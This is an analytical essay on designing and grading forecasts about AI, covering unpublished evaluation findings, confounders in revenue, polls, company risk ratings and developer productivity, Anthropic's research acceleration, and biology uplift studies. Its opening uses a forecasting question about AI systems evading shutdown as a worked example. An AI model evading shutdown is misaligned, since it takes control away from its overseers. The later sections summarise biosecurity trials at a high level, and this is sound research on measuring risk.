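The earlier question about AI evading shutdown had a VOI of 4.5 percent of the maximum, assuming everyone would learn of any such finding. Suppose instead that only 60 percent of the findings are published in time, and that the question resolves as "no" if none is published.

A "yes" would still raise the forecaster's estimate of a disaster from 10 to 15 percent, but the probability of a "yes" falls from 50 to 30 percent. Silence would lower the estimate to about 8 percent instead of 5, because there would still be a 29 percent chance that evaluators had made the finding. The VOI falls to 1.7 percent of the maximum, so the question loses more than 60 percent of its value when 40 percent of the findings go missing.

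This assumes that publication has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. But the people who decide whether to publish usually know the result, and it may affect their decision. A company may hide an alarming finding to avoid bad publicity. Or it may feel obliged to publish an alarming finding but consider a mild one too dull to write up. The table shows how much this matters. In the last three rows, evaluators make the finding equally often and 60 percent of findings are published.

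| Which findings appear in time | Chance of disaster after a report | After silence | Percent of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 15% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 60%, regardless of the danger | 15% | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| 30% if disaster is coming, 65% if not | 7.5% | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| 90% if disaster is coming, 55% if not | 22.5% | 4.6% | 10.3% |

If companies hide their worst findings, a report is mildly reassuring and the absence of one is mildly worrying. If they publish mostly their worst findings, the question is more informative than it would be if they published everything, because the decision to publish is evidence too. An asker who does not know which practice companies follow cannot tell whether a report should make them more or less worried.

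The lack of a report is also stronger evidence against some events than against others. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 predictions that this annual review has graded since 2018, including one that the US Supreme Court would strike down an executive order against state AI laws. The graders found no such ruling, and since the court publishes its rulings, they could be confident that none existed.

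The graders had reason to be much less confident about a 2022 prediction that DeepMind would train a 10-billion-parameter model of a particular kind. They counted it as a miss because they knew of no such "publicly disclosed research", but DeepMind could have trained the model without announcing it. Another prediction from that year was that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla. The graders counted it as a hit because GPT-4 had "reportedly" used about 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. That figure was unofficial, and it is about nine times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion.

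A prediction from 2025 had two parts that unpublished results affect differently. It said that a major retailer would *report* more than 5 percent of its online sales coming from purchases made by AI agents, and that spending on AI-agent advertising would reach $5 billion. If no retailer reports such a figure, the first part is false, whatever the actual sales. The second part could be true even if nobody publishes a total. The State of AI Report counted the whole prediction as a miss because neither figure "was established".

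The timing of grading also matters. The report came out before the November 2026 elections, when no one could yet say whether opposition to data centers had affected the results, but it lists that prediction as a partial hit. Half credit is an odd grade for a prediction whose answer is not yet known, though it may be fair for one that came half true.

### Asking what was true, and waiting for the evidence

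The most direct remedy is to ask what was true by the deadline and allow later publications as evidence. For example, a question writer could ask whether any model released by December 31 scores above 90 percent on a named test, according to results published by March 31. Without the release cutoff, models released after December 31 would also count. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model released three months later could have a time horizon 1.8 times as long.

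The table below shows the effect of a grace period for the event with an 80 percent chance. The last column assumes that the same share of findings would appear for the question about evading shutdown.

| Grace period | Share of events published in time | Correct forecast | VOI of the shutdown question, as percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% | 1.7% |
| 3 months | 73% | 58% | 2.3% |
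| 6 months | 77% | 62% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 64% | 2.8% |

Most of the benefit of waiting for late results comes in the first three months. Waiting longer helps little, because most of the results still missing by then will never be published. Waiting also delays the answer, which is a serious drawback in a field where time horizons can triple in six months. Someone has to establish when the event happened, which is easy for a model with a known release date but hard for a secret internal system. Testers may also have found better tools for an old model by March, so its score could be higher than anyone could have achieved in December.

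### Naming a fallback, or paying for the test

The criteria can name a second evaluator to use if the main resolution source publishes nothing. This is easy, but the two evaluators may not measure the same thing. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, note that laboratories use different versions, tools and settings even when they report the same benchmark. On FrontierMath, switching from AI Digest's starting figure for o3 to Epoch AI's would have lowered the score by more than five points. A question writer can reduce the problem by using the same evaluator for the starting figure and the answer, or by publishing both evaluators' figures for an existing model so that forecasters can see the gap.

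A fallback also needs to cover changes to the test itself. In Manifold's question about the Epoch Capabilities Index, the resolver will use the latest official scores if Epoch AI revises its method, but may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous if their meaning has changed. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allows a new set of METR tasks to settle the question if it is a "clear successor" and its tasks are about as difficult as old tasks of the same length.

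That second condition may be hard to apply. When METR expanded its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since the start of 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That is a drop from about 3.6 months to 2.9, which are in different answer ranges on Manifold, with another range between them. METR has changed its tasks again since then, so whoever settles the question will have to decide whether the old and new tasks are comparable. A looser rule would make the question easier to resolve but let a change of tasks look like a change in AI progress.

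Paying for the missing test means that whether it gets run doesn't depend on someone else's priorities. According to AI Digest's material for respondents, the best RE-Bench runs at the end of 2024 cost between $600 and $1,500. At those prices, testing two rivals of Gemini 3 Pro on all seven problems would have cost at most $3,000, plus staff time. Newer models may cost more to run because they can work on a problem for longer. Human comparisons cost more, an estimated $10,000 for the best of eight expert attempts, but METR had already paid for those.

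For a survey with more than 400 respondents, this seems a good use of money.

Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps private, even if they have the money, and those models matter most for many questions about danger.

### Rules for partial results and annulment

When a result covers only some of the tasks, the resolver can calculate the lowest and highest scores possible on the full test. If both lead to the same answer, the question can be resolved without the missing tasks. For example, a question about whether the best Cybench score would exceed 62 percent could resolve "yes", since the lowest possible score was 80 percent. On RE-Bench, the possible scores ran from 0.81 to 1.53, so a question about whether the score would exceed 1.1 could not be resolved this way.

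This rule is fair and easy to state in advance, but it leaves more questions unsettled than a looser rule would. A looser rule might accept the published average if it covers at least 90 percent of the tasks, but that would sometimes reward a developer for leaving out the hard ones. Any rule will leave some decisions to a person, who should have no stake in the outcome. Eli Lifland made these decisions for the 2025 survey, and the AI Futures Project reports that he stayed anonymous on its leaderboard for that reason.

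The last resort is *annulment*, which means cancelling a question because nobody can settle it fairly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8 percent, and estimates a rate of about 4 percent for 1,499 AI-written questions. An expert checked 100 of the AI-written questions and found three that needed annulment, all because of missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two had never published the required figures.

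The AI system that resolved the full set annulled only five questions, though the expert's sample suggests that nearly 60 should have been annulled. The system tended to accept search results without checking whether the source was allowed. The expert took 13 minutes to check each question carefully, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

Annulling questions wastes forecasters' work and can bias the set of questions that remain. Suppose developers announce when a model passes a dangerous threshold but never when one stays below it. If the organizers annul every question for which nobody reports a result, all the remaining questions will resolve "yes", and forecasters can earn a perfect score by always answering 100 percent.

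Annulment works better when evaluators have promised to publish the result either way. If 60 percent of both the "yes" and the "no" findings about evading shutdown appeared in time, and the organizers annulled the question in the remaining cases, its VOI would be 2.7 percent of the maximum, compared with 1.7 percent when silence counts as "no". A grace period of six months or more would add about as much but delay the answer. Evaluators would have to agree to publish before anyone knows the result, which is also when a company has the least reason to refuse.

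## What else moves revenue, polls, risk ratings and productivity figures?

A company or pollster can publish a figure on time and in full, and the figure may still have moved because of a confounder, a cause other than the target. (Statisticians often reserve the word for something that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect.) Someone might forecast AI companies' revenue, for example, because they want to know how useful AI is becoming. The causes then look like this:

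AI's usefulness → revenue ← prices, accounting rules, the mix of companies

Revenue can rise because AI became more useful or because companies raised prices or changed their accounting, so a rise alone does not show why it happened. Suppose an asker sees a 50 percent chance that AI will become much more useful this year and, independently, a 40 percent chance of such a price or accounting change. Suppose also that either would double revenue and nothing else would. The chance of a doubling is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70 percent. If revenue doubles, the probability that AI became much more useful rises from 50 percent to 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent.

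If the asker then learns that prices went up, the probability falls back to 50 percent, because revenue would have doubled anyway. If they learn that neither prices nor accounting changed, the probability rises to 100 percent. The revenue question alone has 40 percent of the maximum VOI, and 60 percent when the asker also learns whether prices or accounting changed.

### Revenue

Revenue is roughly the price multiplied by the amount sold. It doubles whether customers use eight times as much AI at a quarter of the price or the same amount at twice the price. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects fierce competition from open-source models to keep prices below the value customers get. If so, revenue understates how useful AI is, and the gap between revenue and value could change before the forecast resolves.

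Accounting can change a company's reported revenue even when customers pay the same amount. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, the AI developer might record $100 or $80, depending on how it treats the sale. Accounting was part of the reason OpenAI's annualized revenue fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion in 2026.

Combined AI revenue can also accelerate when no company's own growth does, because the faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion. If OpenAI then grew 3.5-fold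 every year and Anthropic tenfold, their total would grow 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second. The eightfold pace has not lasted. The latest combined figure, about $118 billion, is a little under four times that of December 2025.

The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked for *annualized* revenue, which is December's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, this is much larger than its total revenue for the year. If annualized revenue rose from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion at a steady percentage rate, the total for the year would be (30.4 − 6.4) / ln(30.4/6.4), or about $15.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion would have been very close if the survey had asked for that total.

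Cotra's forecast of about $17 billion was also close to the actual total for 2025, and at first she thought she had misread the question. Then she realized that she had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was also annualized. Of the 33 respondents' explanations that Epoch AI read, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. A few people may have misread the question, but this probably does not explain most of the error.

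A better explanation begins with the starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the figure for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. We can split the miss into two factors:

outcome / forecast = (true start / stated start) × (actual growth / expected growth)

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.40)

1.90 ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The outdated starting figure made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and faster growth than expected made it too low by a further factor of 1.40, so each accounts for about half of the miss. This split assumes that respondents multiplied the survey's figure by the growth they expected. Someone who knew that the true figure was $6.4 billion and expected 2.5-fold growth would also have forecast $16 billion, but their error would have been entirely about growth. In many of the explanations Epoch AI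 read, respondents mentioned growth of two- to threefold a year, which is less than the 3.4-fold growth that the split assumes. Some may therefore have started from a higher figure, in which case the outdated figure explains less than half of the miss.

### Public concern

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. AI Digest used the share who named computers or advances in technology as its measure of public concern about AI. Anyone who worries about AI but worries more about prices or immigration will probably name those instead. If 5 percent of people name AI because they worry about it slightly more than the cost of living, a jump in prices could cut that share to almost nothing without anyone becoming less worried about AI.

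The category is also broader than AI, so a response about social media or smartphones might count. In a poll of 1,000 people, the survey's final figure of 0.625 percent would be only about six people, so chance alone could easily put a single month's result anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. Averaging several months helps, but Epoch AI notes that the answer then depends somewhat on which months one averages.

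Cotra calls the share of people who name AI as the top problem an awkward measure. She would prefer AI's median rank among issues, though she knows of no regular poll that measures it. Pollsters would ask people to rank a list of problems, then report where the middle respondent placed AI. If AI moved from twelfth to fifth place for the typical American, the median rank would show it, while the share naming it as the top problem might hardly change. But rank is also relative, so AI would move up if other problems eased, and its place would depend on which problems the pollster listed.

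Competition from other issues is a confounder if the goal is to track how frightened people are of AI. A question about how worried people feel would work better for that, provided pollsters repeat it in the same words. But the competition is part of the target for someone who wants to know whether politicians will feel pressure to act, because politicians have to choose between issues.

Cotra also forecast the gap between optimists and pessimists about AI, using a poll by David Shor in which optimists led by 4.4 points. Rival issues affect this gap less, but 24 percent of respondents were unsure. If most of them became pessimists, pessimists would lead by a wide margin even if no optimist changed their mind.

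### Company risk ratings

The risk rating a company gives its model depends on what the model can do, how the company defines each level and how sure it wants to be before raising the rating. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework had four levels, from low to critical. A model could reach "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving people with basic training enough help to create a CBRN threat.

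Many respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that models would struggle to develop truly novel threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but the question still resolved "yes" because Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 gave non-experts enough help to meet the second condition. Someone who saw only the "yes" might have drawn the wrong conclusion about novel threats.

Companies can also raise a model's risk rating as a precaution. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected when the group counted higher ratings from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that bioweapon capabilities were on track with its forecasts. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections, and OpenAI had said only that it expected upcoming models to reach the high level. If two companies agree that a model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, but one raises its rating when that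 chance passes 20 percent and the other when it passes 50 percent, they will rate the model differently. Either company could also change its rating later by becoming more or less cautious. Trials in which novices try laboratory work with or without AI come closer to measuring the capabilities themselves.

A company can also drop a risk category, as OpenAI did with persuasion, and leave a forecast question about it without an answer. The question writer could have named a particular persuasion test as a fallback, or asked an outside panel to apply OpenAI's old definition. Dropped categories are a bigger problem if companies tend to drop them when their ratings are about to rise, because the remaining questions would then make AI look safer than it is. One dropped category is too little evidence to tell whether companies do this.

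Outside reviewers can help separate a company's judgment from its models' abilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Questions about the threshold and about catastrophic risk could therefore have had different answers. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

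### Developer productivity

*Uplift* is how much access to AI improves people's performance. Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't measures uplift poorly, because the two groups may differ in skill or in the difficulty of their work. METR avoided this problem in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

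Tasks took developers 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20 percent. METR (2026) puts their average overestimate at 40 percentage points and cites it as a reason to doubt what people report about their own productivity. A forecast question resolved by asking the developers would have had the opposite answer from one resolved by timing them.

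METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. By then many developers were using AI agents, and this time the results pointed towards a speedup.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
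| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) thinks these figures probably understate how much developers gained from AI by early 2026, because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

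A developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 90 percent on the other three, or about 30 percent overall. If the developer withholds the three tasks where AI helps most, even a perfectly randomized trial will find a saving of only 5 percent. Randomization makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but only among the tasks that developers submit.

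METR's selection problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers may be the ones a forecaster most wants to know about, since they use AI the most. METR also found two smaller problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably a bad proxy for AI's real effect on these developers.

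Counting output instead of hours brings other problems. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) gives reasons why the amount of code they write may overstate their gains. AI may write longer programs for the same job, or speed up work that nobody would have bothered with before and that is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. If a researcher writes five times as much code, and each additional line is worth a tenth as much as an original one, the total value is only 1.4 times as high.

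The lack of good measurements also affected the grading of *AI 2027*. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, but the prediction about uplift did much worse. In reply to a reader, the group said it had set its estimate for early 2025 too high because it published the scenario before METR's first trial came out. It now thought uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for early 2025.

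Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario predicted uplift would rise from 10 to 30 percent over the year, but it actually rose from −5 to 10 percent. The real increase would be 15 points, three-quarters of the predicted 20. But a grader who measured progress from the scenario's starting figure would find none. The AI Futures Project thinks the prediction's grade was "arguably" too harsh, though it is still very unsure of the true level of uplift. As with the revenue forecast, an error in the starting figure looked like an error about the pace of change.

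### The speed of research at Anthropic

Developers' time is only one factor in how fast AI improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the most detailed outside attempt to get that evidence. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

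METR first estimated how much progress had accelerated. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit about equally well. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, based partly on evidence it could not publish, though the team was not unanimous.

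When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Low earlier scores would make later progress look faster than it was. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would have the same effect, because the estimate is the ratio of the new pace to the old one.

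METR was confident that computing power for training models had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. Hiring was harder to rule out, and one researcher thought it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but that with AI they tried far more ideas. METR judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Its guess of 80 percent for AI's share applies to the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the causes.

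New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in capabilities and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People can invent such methods without help from AI. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind Mythos Preview's jump in capabilities and said the gains it could identify came from human research. It considered the details too sensitive to publish but gave external reviewers more information.

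The share due to AI also depends on how one counts computing power for *experiments*, which is separate from the power used to train the finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more of it, so that they can test their additional ideas. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 percent to less than half. He uses a model in which

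software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI triples the work that researchers can do, software progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. If the company also triples its computing power for experiments, progress speeds up by a factor of three. All of that speedup is due to AI if the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, since neither increase would have happened without AI. But if one wants to know what AI can do when computing power is limited, for example by regulation, the relevant factor is 1.8. A forecast question about the share of progress "due to AI" needs to specify whether it counts the effect of the extra computing power.

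Even people who agree on the causes can give very different numbers for how much AI speeds up research. The table shows four estimates for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

| What is speeding up | Estimated factor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models' capabilities on well-specified tasks, from all causes | About 2 | METR |
| Progress in algorithms and training methods | About 2 to 3 | Cotra |
| Researchers' labor | About 10, very uncertain | Cotra |
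| Staff's own work, by their own account | About 12 | Informal polls, reported by Brinsa |

Cotra derives her two figures from METR's. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If methods had supplied 60 percent of the old pace and computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the desired factor, so improving methods two to three times as fast requires speeding up labor four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

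Cotra's estimate is close to the staff's figure of 12, but that agreement is weak support, because employees answered Slack polls with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In its July note, METR guessed that overall research would move twice as fast once researchers were sped up about 3.5 times, which is what an exponent of 0.55 implies. The 3.5 figure is much lower than Cotra's mainly because she was explaining a doubling of total progress, including the part from training compute, and added an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

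Outsiders cannot settle these disagreements from METR's report. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw material it could not describe publicly, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were also redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made the work harder to check. Even full publication might not have settled the disagreements. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain.

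Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The check would have been a chance to look for another cause of faster progress, since moving computing power from safety to capabilities could speed up progress without any help from AI.

### Randomization, decomposition and paired metrics

Randomization is the best protection against causes that nobody has thought of, because it balances them between the groups, but it requires people who will accept either assignment. METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from withholding the ones where AI helps most, though the tasks would then be less like their own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce selective submission of tasks but make it even harder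 to recruit developers who rely on AI. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more of them to take part. None of these designs would show how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI, because there is no identical company working without AI to compare it with.

Decomposition means asking about the parts of a metric separately. AI Digest could have asked how many times larger annualized revenue would be in December 2025 than in December 2024, using the latest available reports for both figures. The outdated $4.7 billion would then have mattered much less. Asking about OpenAI and Anthropic separately would also have shown whether either company's revenue was accelerating. The parts that determine the speed of AI research interact, so people have to agree on a model of how they combine before they can say how much each contributed.

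A paired metric is a second measurement that helps interpret the first. Someone who uses revenue to track usefulness could also ask how much customers use the models and whether prices or accounting rules have changed. They could pair a risk rating with scores on the tests behind it, and Gallup's question with one about how worried people are about AI. In the example at the start of this section, the second question raised the VOI from 40 to 60 percent of the maximum. The remaining 40 percent is lost because prices or accounting change in some years, and revenue then provides no information about usefulness. For research at Anthropic, a useful pair would be the company's rate of progress and the computing power its researchers use in experiments. If Anthropic published both every year, outsiders could check whether experiment compute had grown as much as Tadepalli's argument requires.

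## Does a benchmark or a trial say more about biological risk?

A company's risk rating depends partly on how cautious the company is, so people who fear that AI could help someone cause an epidemic have looked for measures that outsiders can check. Researchers have used a written benchmark that compares AI models with virologists, and a randomized trial in which beginners work in a laboratory with or without AI. AI passed the benchmark in April 2025, years before most experts expected, but it made no clear difference in the trial that summer.

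### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about fixing problems that come up in virology experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test in early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

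Most participants did not expect AI to match the team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to compare current models with the virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

Judging by the experts' stated beliefs, this was a very good question. If an expert held both median views and gave AI a 10 percent chance of matching the team in time, the question would have about 7.5 percent of the maximum VOI. That is more than superforecasters gave any of the questions about extinction in the interview study.

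Another answer in the same survey makes the 1.5 percent figure harder to trust. The experts' median estimate was 1.25 percent for a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Making a virus is much closer to the danger than answering questions about experiments, so one would expect this estimate to be far higher than the other. The difference between 1.25 and 1.5 may be noise, but the experts apparently treated a pass on a written test as seriously as a widespread practical ability. They may have reasoned that such an early pass would mean AI was advancing faster than they had thought.

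### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical ability directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The research nonprofit Active Site ran their trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

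Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many participants finished all three "core" tasks.

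| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the other finished all three. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells (p = .059), where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 percent credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62).

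### What forecasters had expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict, before the results came out, how many participants would finish the core tasks. The last column of the table shows each forecaster group's median forecast for the AI group divided by its median forecast for the internet group.

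| Forecasters | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | – |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters predicted success rates most accurately and virologists least accurately, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Someone interested in how much AI helps would care more about the ratio of success rates with and without AI, which the virologists predicted best. They greatly overestimated how often beginners would succeed but expected AI to add relatively little.

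The trial was also much better at testing the success rates than the ratio. If AI had really given each beginner a 27 percent chance of finishing, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3, and two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, and they calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

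The result is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not let beginners do this work routinely, but it does little to show whether the models helped slightly or not at all.

### Why AI could pass the test and hardly change the trial

The benchmark compares AI with virologists, while the trial compares beginners who have AI with beginners who have the internet. AI can therefore outscore every virologist on the benchmark and still give beginners little extra help, if they can learn as much from videos. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

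Experts wrote the benchmark's questions in technical language. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and recognize a bad answer. A photograph may be the easiest way for a beginner to describe a problem, but 40 percent of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image, even though the participants had four hours of training in using AI. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think that AI was helping them less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

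Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares the work of biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and failing many times. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly notes that memorizing a driver's manual doesn't show how well someone can drive.

A study of beginners on written tasks helps to separate these explanations. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the two studies. Beginners can evidently get a lot of help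 from AI when the task is to produce a correct answer, so inexperience with AI cannot fully explain the trial's result. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill held back the trial's participants.

That conclusion now looks too simple. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, examines the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looks at DNA assembly, a task that begins with a planning step people can do entirely on a computer. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21 percent) went on to succeed, which made the hands-on part look like the main obstacle.

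But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had a workable plan in their final attempt, and the transcripts showed that the models had often given bad advice. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent. If good advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and the same share had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who found a workable plan despite bad advice were presumably more capable than the rest. Still, part of the gap between the benchmark and the trial came from the models. They were good at questions about fixing experiments but unreliable at a different kind of problem that the beginners also had to solve.

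### How far the trial's result extends

This matters for interpreting the trial today, because models can improve at planning much faster than beginners can improve at hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes and coped better with poorly written questions. The trial's participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. A repeat with current models could well show a larger effect.

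The trial may have understated how useful AI would be to a determined person, because participants had only eight weeks, could not study between sessions and could not ask anyone for help online. But the work was also easier than it would be outside the trial. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let people do them separately, so even someone who finished everything had not shown that they could carry out a whole project alone.

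Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute was more worried in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, compared with using only the internet. That is close to the fourfold gain on written problems, and writing a plan is also where one would expect AI to help most. The institute also says that its internal studies found beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. However, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI a great deal but it helped them less in the laboratory.

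None of this shows what AI does for people who already have some training. They can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, and may need help with only one or two steps. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), thinks researchers should start piloting studies of experts now, though experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. *From Protocol to Pipette* points to another gap, which is that a beginner might have AI design the work and leave trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out. In both cases the difficulty of hands-on work would matter much less, and a benchmark might be the better guide to the risk.

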